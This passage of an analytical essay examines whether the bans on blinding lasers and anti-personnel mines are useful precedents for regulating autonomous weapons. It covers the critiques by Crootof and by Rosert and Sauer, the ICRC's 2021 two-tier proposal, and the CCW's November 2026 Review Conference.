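| It alarms the public and activists | Yes | Yes |
| States are committed to regulating it | Not discussed | Most developers and users are not |
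| The ban is clear and narrow | Yes | No: no agreed definition |
| Others can identify violations | Not discussed | Very hard to do |

Crootof thought that only the ninth condition, public concern and the activism that goes with it, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. She considered the rest irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable. States that gave up blinding lasers knew exactly what they were losing, and they lost little because they could still use lasers to aim weapons or dazzle people temporarily. She thought autonomous weapons had more in common with crossbows and submarines, which states had tried and failed to ban.

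The scoring has limits. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof 2015), the longer article behind the eight characteristics, reviews nine attempted bans, including the one on blinding lasers, so its list was bound to suit the laser ban. Lasers would also do badly on two of the conditions Crootof left out of her discussion, since they are not indiscriminate and violations are hard to prove. The ban has lasted anyway, so a ban can evidently last even if the weapon does not meet all twelve conditions.

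Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, report that Crootof and Watts both regard a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important of these conditions. The two weapons also differ most in effectiveness. Scharre and Lamberth agree with Crootof about clarity, and cite the laser ban as the kind of simple rule that states can follow. They think a ban on all military uses of AI is probably unachievable.

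Part of the dispute was over whether autonomous weapons already existed. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons "do not exist yet" and were years away. Crootof counted any weapon that can select and engage targets independently, which included several in service, such as Israeli and British missiles and Chinese and Russian sea mines that release torpedoes autonomously. She argued that the whole class could not be inherently unlawful, since armies were already using such weapons lawfully. She also listed systems said to be guarding borders in Israel, Russia and South Korea. The ICRC was more cautious about armed sentry systems, writing in 2018 that, as far as it knew, those in the field still needed a person's permission to fire.

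The 2015 premise no longer holds. In April 2023 the ICRC's president described a "rapid development of autonomous weapon systems" (Spoljaric (2023), in *ICRC President calls for new, binding international constraints*). The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* now describes an arms race in deploying military AI as well as developing it. States can still ban particular autonomous weapons before anyone fields them, but it is too late to regulate the technology as a whole in advance.

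### More urgent or less likely?

Human Rights Watch had anticipated much of this objection. It acknowledged that blinding lasers were one type of weapon while autonomous weapons were a broad class, and that lasers would not have transformed warfare as autonomous weapons might. It concluded that these differences made a ban "even more pressing", because without one, an arms race and far wider harm to civilians could follow.

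Crootof objected, correctly, that this argument did not address whether states would agree to give the weapons up. Both sides could be right, because a weapon that could transform warfare is more dangerous to leave unregulated, and it is also harder to persuade armies to renounce it. But Human Rights Watch was offering the laser ban as a precedent, meaning evidence that states would agree to give up another weapon. The precedent therefore matters only if states are willing, and the memorandum gave little reason to expect that those with the most to lose would be.

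She wanted the weapons regulated because she feared that hackers might take control of them, that nobody would answer for crimes involving them, and that they would make it politically easier to go to war. She preferred a new framework treaty with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation. Failing that, she supported Human Rights Watch's request for a Group of Governmental Experts. CCW states created one at the end of 2016, but gave it a mandate only to discuss the weapons, not to negotiate a treaty.

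### Borrowing the argument against mines

The campaign had also taken its main legal argument from the mine ban. A mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and campaigners said that an autonomous weapon would be just as indiscriminate. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists who supported a ban, thought this argument was a mistake. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), they pointed out that it works only as long as machines cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. No improvement will make an ordinary pressure mine able to do so, but software might become able to. If it did, the legal objection would disappear. Even before then, governments could answer the objection by using the weapons only where they expected no civilians, for example on the high seas.

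Rosert and Sauer thought such progress unlikely but not impossible. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), participants at its expert meeting that March noted that civilian robots were incapable of complex reasoning. AI systems have since become capable of it. The argument that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate is therefore a riskier basis for a permanent ban than it was in 2014, though this progress does not show that a weapon can recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier in battle.

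They proposed to put human dignity first. They argued that a machine that kills someone has reduced that person to a data point, and that this is wrong even if the victim is a soldier and the machine never makes a mistake. When critics complained that dignity is vague, they replied that the law of war already depends on proportionality and unnecessary suffering, which are also vague. The dignity argument brings the case against autonomous weapons closer to the case for the laser ban, which also protected soldiers whom the enemy could lawfully kill. But the ICRC could describe a burnt retina to doubtful officials, and there is no comparable medical evidence of an injury to dignity. The argument also applies to artillery shells, which armies accept even though a shell takes no more account of the person it kills.

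In 2020 the same two scholars compared the campaign with the earlier ones against blinding lasers and mines in terms of issue, actors and institution. They found that the issue differed most. "Blinding is cruel" and "mines maim civilians" are simple messages about visible injuries. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and it leaves no characteristic wound. The phrase "killer robots" attracted attention but made the subject sound like science fiction. A similar futuristic image had made blinding lasers seem less urgent when diplomats first discussed them in the 1970s.

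The actors looked more alike. By May 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries and was lobbying much as the earlier campaigns had done. But only 30 states supported a ban, Austria was the only one from the European Union, and no country had taken the lead as Sweden had on lasers and Canada on mines. The count of 30 no longer reflects how many governments are concerned. The ICRC (2025) cites a statement on autonomous weapons that 70 states joined at the UN in October 2022, although joining a statement commits a government to much less than supporting a ban.

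The CCW's practice of deciding by consensus was blocking progress, and campaigners were talking of leaving the CCW, as the mine campaign had. The two scholars thought this was premature with so few governments in support. They suggested challenging the practice instead, because the convention does not strictly require consensus and its members could in theory vote. They also advised the campaign to ask for a legal duty to keep weapons under human control, which would avoid the need to define a category of banned weapons. The campaign had already begun to move toward this position in 2019.

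All three critics wanted some form of international regulation, and they were criticising the campaign's proposal for a total ban. The ICRC (2021) did not publish its own, narrower proposal until May 2021.

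## The ICRC's own argument from the two bans, 2021 to 2026

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC asked states to adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons. Until then it had left open whether the limits it wanted should be law, policy or shared military practice, as the ICRC (2021) explained in a background paper. It now proposed to prohibit two kinds of AWS:

- unpredictable weapons, whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
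- anti-personnel weapons, meaning those that armies design or use to apply force to human beings

Every other AWS would remain legal but restricted. Armies could direct them only at things that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, not at a lorry that soldiers are using. They would have to limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes, keep the weapons away from civilians, and have someone on hand who could switch them off. Diplomats call this combination of bans and restrictions the two-tier approach.

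The ICRC based the restrictions largely on what armed forces already did. Many AWS in service were fixed in place, most operated away from civilians, and almost all had a human supervisor. The ICRC also asked armies to give up AWS used against people, though it knew of none in use apart from mines. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected many states to take their cues from the proposal, according to Defense One (2021).

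The ICRC also began to cite its own history. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, his speech launching the position as ICRC president, Maurer named the 1868 declaration on exploding bullets and the laser ban as rules that states had made "preventively". The ICRC made the full argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, published in October 2025, and in a revised edition dated December 2025. Both editions draw lessons from how a weapon is triggered, whether it targets people, and how early states act.

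### Mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons

A soldier who lays a mine does not know who will set it off, and the ICRC argues that the user of any autonomous weapon is in much the same position. The weapon compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, such as the shape, heat and speed of a type of vehicle, and strikes if they match. The user chooses the profile but not the particular target or the exact time and place of the strike.

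In 2021 the ICRC made only brief use of the comparison. It noted that others had described mines as crude AWS, and called the Mine Ban Convention a precedent for excluding weapons that people trigger. It relied on the comparison more heavily in a statement to the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The ICRC had been hearing that there was too little evidence of humanitarian harm to justify new rules. The ICRC replied that the dangers of "victim-activated weapons" were well documented, and that states had already responded to them with three sets of rules on mines. (The ICRC's website dates this statement to March 2021. It must be from March 2022, because it places the 1868 declaration 154 years in the past.)

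This is only a partial answer. The ICRC's hospital records show the harm caused by weapons that go off regardless of who triggers them. But mines did much of their harm after the fighting ended, because they stayed active for years. A drone that searches for a radar for an hour and then destroys itself does not leave that danger behind. The record on mines is therefore good evidence for limiting how long an autonomous weapon stays active, but weaker evidence about what one would do during a battle.

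The ICRC does propose such limits, and it calls the older rules "indicative baselines" for them. Several have a close counterpart in its proposal.

| Earlier rule | Limit the ICRC proposes for AWS |
|---|---|
| Sea mines must become harmless if the user loses control of them (1907) | If nobody can intervene, the weapon must destroy or neutralise itself |
| Armies must limit how long certain landmines work (1996) | A limit on how long the weapon operates |
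| Armies must fence and monitor certain minefields (1996) | Use only where there are no civilians, under human supervision |
| To escape the ban on cluster munitions, a weapon must carry fewer than ten bomblets, each aimed at a single object (2008) | A limit on the number of strikes |

The ICRC's March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* proposed treaty language based on the comparison. The draft would ban any autonomous weapon system triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the phrase that defines an anti-personnel mine. It also follows the mine treaty in covering development, production and stockpiling, whereas the laser protocol bans only use and transfer.

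The history of mines also raises a difficulty for the second tier, because most states eventually decided that restrictions on mines were not enough. The proposed limits on area, duration and the presence of civilians would depend on the same discipline that the ICRC's 1996 study found lacking in how armies laid mines. The self-destruct requirement would also depend on that discipline, and the ICRC itself warned in 2025 that mines designed to self-destruct often fail to do so. The ICRC's best answer is that the restrictions would apply only to weapons aimed at objects, and that self-destruction would be a fallback for when no operator can intervene.

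The comparison is least exact for weapons that classify what they detect because, as Rosert and Sauer had warned, software may become able to tell a soldier from a child. The ICRC's draft allows for this by also banning any AWS whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons", however well it recognises them. Its reason is that a person's legal status depends on conduct and intention, and can change between launch and strike. A soldier may surrender or collapse from a wound, while a warship's status is much more stable. A civilian may take part in the fighting in many ways, and the ICRC doubts that any profile could cover them all.

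Proponents reply that machines may apply the law better than frightened or tired soldiers. The ICRC rejects this comparison. It instead compares a person who attacks a target of their choice with a person who launches an autonomous weapon at targets they have not specifically chosen, and maintains that the second person will always find it harder to foresee the effects. The ICRC is right that the second person knows less, but that does not settle which attack would kill fewer civilians. A drone pilot with a poor picture may choose the wrong target, a mistake that a good classifier might have avoided.

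How closely an AWS resembles a mine also depends on how it is used. A gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it either, but he chooses the trench and the moment. The more tightly an army limits the area and duration of an AWS attack, the more the weapon's user resembles the gunner. This is why the ICRC can accept some autonomous weapons, but it also means that the way these weapons are triggered cannot by itself justify banning all those that target people.

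### People and objects

To support that ban, the ICRC points out that older treaties often protect people more strongly than objects. States banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and lasers designed to blind people but not lasers that destroy equipment. They also banned exploding bullets, expanding bullets, and fragments that X-rays cannot detect because of what they do inside the human body. The ICRC adds that none of these bans stopped armies from developing similar technology for use against objects.

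The Mine Ban Convention fits the proposal better than the ICRC's summary suggests. It bans only mines that the victim sets off, so a soldier may still watch an enemy patrol and detonate a mine by command. States have therefore already accepted for one weapon the rule that the ICRC wants for all autonomous weapons, which is that people may use them to kill but may not leave them to strike whoever triggers them.

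The laser protocol, by contrast, prohibits only lasers designed to blind permanently and leaves armies free to use other lasers on people. The ICRC's *Views and Recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference* (2021) reported significant changes since the protocol came into force, including the development and use of lasers that dazzle people temporarily. The protocol is thus a precedent for banning weapons designed to cause a particular injury. Autonomous weapons cause no particular injury, because a bullet makes the same wound whether a soldier or a sensor fires it.

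That leaves the ICRC with two reasons for banning anti-personnel AWS: the high risk of unlawful attacks and the ethical objection to letting a machine process determine who dies. The 2025 paper explains the legal risk at length but expressly excludes the ethical concerns. As a result, much of the case still depends on the 2021 position and earlier work on human dignity.

The line between people and objects also leaves awkward cases. A tank counts as an object even though it has a crew, so an AWS could lawfully destroy it and kill everyone inside, but could not fire on a crew member who climbed out. In 1988, the US Army's lawyers objected to a laser ban because of a similar inconsistency. States adopted the ban anyway, which shows that they can accept such a line.

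But the line may not protect civilians well. Anti-vehicle mines stayed legal, and in 2018 they caused 569 recorded casualties in 23 countries and territories, of whom 53 per cent were civilians. Between 2003 and 2006 CCW states tried and failed to agree a new protocol on these mines. Maurer described the same danger at the 2021 launch, when he said that an AWS programmed to find military transports might attack every bus of a similar shape. The ICRC's second tier of restrictions is meant to prevent this, so it is at least as important to civilians as the ban on targeting people.

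### Acting before a weapon is in use

The ICRC describes the laser ban and the 1868 declaration as the most successful examples of humanitarian disarmament. It argues that "full compliance" was possible because nobody had fielded the weapons. It says the military powers have been reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries do.

Even setting aside the probable use of lasers against eyes before 1995, compliance may have been easy for reasons other than early action. The Pentagon had seen no military need for blinding lasers, and a weapon that armies do not want is less likely to be in the field and easier to ban. Two successful cases are not enough to separate the effect of acting early from the effect of banning a weapon armies did not need.

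The larger problem is that autonomous weapons are in the field. The October 2025 text ended its historical argument with a warning that the "window of opportunity" to regulate them "before they are developed and used in conflicts is closing". Yet earlier in the same text the ICRC had written that the use of such weapons in armed conflict was already a reality. (It also attributed the laser ban to Protocol III, a slip that the revision corrected.)

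In the revised edition, the ICRC replaced the sentence with a warning that, without timely agreement, patterns in the development and use of autonomous weapons "may become difficult to reverse". In a new executive summary, it begins by calling the deployment of these weapons a fact of contemporary conflicts, and praises bans on weapons that were not yet "widely" developed and used. The new wording is more accurate but makes a weaker claim, because the laser ban shows how states can prevent a practice and offers little guidance on reversing one.

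The ICRC has nevertheless kept the laser ban as its leading example. Its June 2026 advocacy paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, calls autonomous weapons "already a reality", then cites Protocol IV as proof that "taking action early pays off" and says that states can and must do the same again. The two statements are compatible if the second refers only to the weapons that the ICRC wants to ban. In 2021 the ICRC could say that no army was known to use autonomous weapons against people, apart from mines. By June 2026 it was describing autonomous weapons in general as spreading fast, and its paper no longer distinguished those used against people.

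### The narrower proposal and the twelve conditions

Crootof had assessed a total ban on autonomous weapons against twelve conditions that help a weapons ban succeed, and found that only public alarm clearly supported it. The ICRC's proposal does better on several of the other conditions.

States have regulated something similar, if one accepts the comparison with mines. The proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons is fairly clear and much narrower than a ban on all autonomous weapons. It would leave existing missile defences alone, so fewer armed forces would have to give up weapons they own. Soldiers and remotely piloted drones can do much of what anti-personnel autonomous weapons would do. Unpredictable weapons almost by definition meet the condition of being inherently indiscriminate, and commanders have their own reasons to avoid them. More governments are also willing to make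 law. Midway through the November 2026 conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

However, the scope of the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is not entirely clear. In 2024 the ICRC was mainly concerned about machine-learning systems whose behaviour can change after an attack begins. The 2025 paper lists weapons "which incorporate machine learning" as likely examples, without that qualification. Read narrowly, the ban would affect few weapons, but a broad reading could cover most of those that use modern AI to recognise targets, including many that armies already regard as reliable. To know which weapons they would be giving up, governments would first have to settle how well a weapon must be understood.

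Military usefulness remains the main obstacle. The ICRC lists advantages that proponents see in AWS, including speed, large numbers, guarding an area without soldiers, and continuing an attack when the enemy jams communications. The last of these matters most for the proposed ban on targeting people, because a remotely piloted drone pursuing infantry becomes useless when it loses its link, while an autonomous one can continue the attack. The ban on blinding lasers did not have to overcome a comparable military need.

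Verification is no easier under the narrower proposal. The ICRC said in 2021 that many remotely controlled weapons could already select targets, and that a software upgrade or "just a change of doctrine" would let them fire as well. An inspector examining such a weapon before a war would learn little about how its owner meant to use it. The laser protocol has lasted without any means of verification, but its members had little reason to cheat.

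The proposal also partly fails the condition on deployment. It exempts the older defensive systems but would restrict weapons already in use, such as drones that circle until their sensors find a target. Armies would have to accept limits on these weapons during wars that give them reason to loosen their existing limits.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

In 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the GGE, said that states would realistically miss the deadline, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. States could at least begin negotiations at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva that November. The ICRC asked the CCW's members to launch negotiations on a new protocol, and in August it called the GGE's draft a "strong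 and sufficient basis" for them.

On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Six days later 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028*.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold writes for a newsletter that openly favours a treaty, and some of his details are second-hand because the final sessions were closed. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal, but by Thursday evening delegations had put all its operative parts in square brackets to mark them as still in dispute. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an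 alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".

The majority then made concessions in stages. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, the proposed text was for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the verb and to the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions, although both words appear in the CCW's full title. By half past three, both the verb and the phrase had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

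The expert group will work on this text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). The deleted phrase was the last trace of the two-tier approach in the mandate. The mandate also now specifies consensus. Rosert and Sauer pointed out in 2020 that CCW members could in theory vote, but a vote will be harder to propose under a text that expressly rules it out.

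Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia. He says both weakened the text, as they had weakened the expert group's report in September, though the specific objections he reports from the last night came from Russia. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. In 1995 one reluctant power had dropped its opposition three weeks before the conference opened, but in 2026 there were at least two reluctant powers, and neither Russia nor the United States dropped its opposition.

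During the conference, the ICRC warned states that they "must act now" to preserve meaningful human control. Three days after the conference ended, ICRC president Spoljaric (2026) addressed the UN Security Council and, in *No weapon, technology or method of war*, restated the principle that nothing should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

### Should supporters leave the CCW?

Løvold concludes that states that want legal rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. In den Bosch had already spoken in March of a risk that some countries would seek a breakaway treaty (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*).

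The mine ban is the obvious model, because its supporters avoided the veto by negotiating outside the CCW. Just over 40 states began that effort, and more than twice as many now say they want binding rules on autonomous weapons. Waiting until 2028 also has a drawback if the ICRC is right that military practice is becoming harder to reverse.

The figure of 98 may overstate how many would follow, though. Governments risk little by supporting a protocol that they expect Russia to block, and some of the 98 might hesitate to bind themselves alone. Countries that showed restraint without joining the mine ban, such as the United States, may find autonomous weapons much harder to forgo than mines. Five members of the mine treaty have left it because they fear Russia, one of the two states that a breakaway treaty would not bind.

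States could negotiate a ban outside the CCW and still work within it. They kept the CCW's Amended Protocol II when they made the Mine Ban Convention, and the protocol still binds the United States, Russia and China, which never accepted the ban. The two-tier approach could be divided in the same way, with willing states prohibiting anti-personnel AWS among themselves while the CCW worked on restrictions for everyone. The ICRC left room for this in 2021, when it named a CCW protocol as one possible route to binding rules. However, governments might use each forum as an excuse to do less in the other. The CCW had also already produced a binding protocol on mines in 1996, before some states left to negotiate a ban, whereas on autonomous weapons it has so far produced only a mandate to continue discussions.
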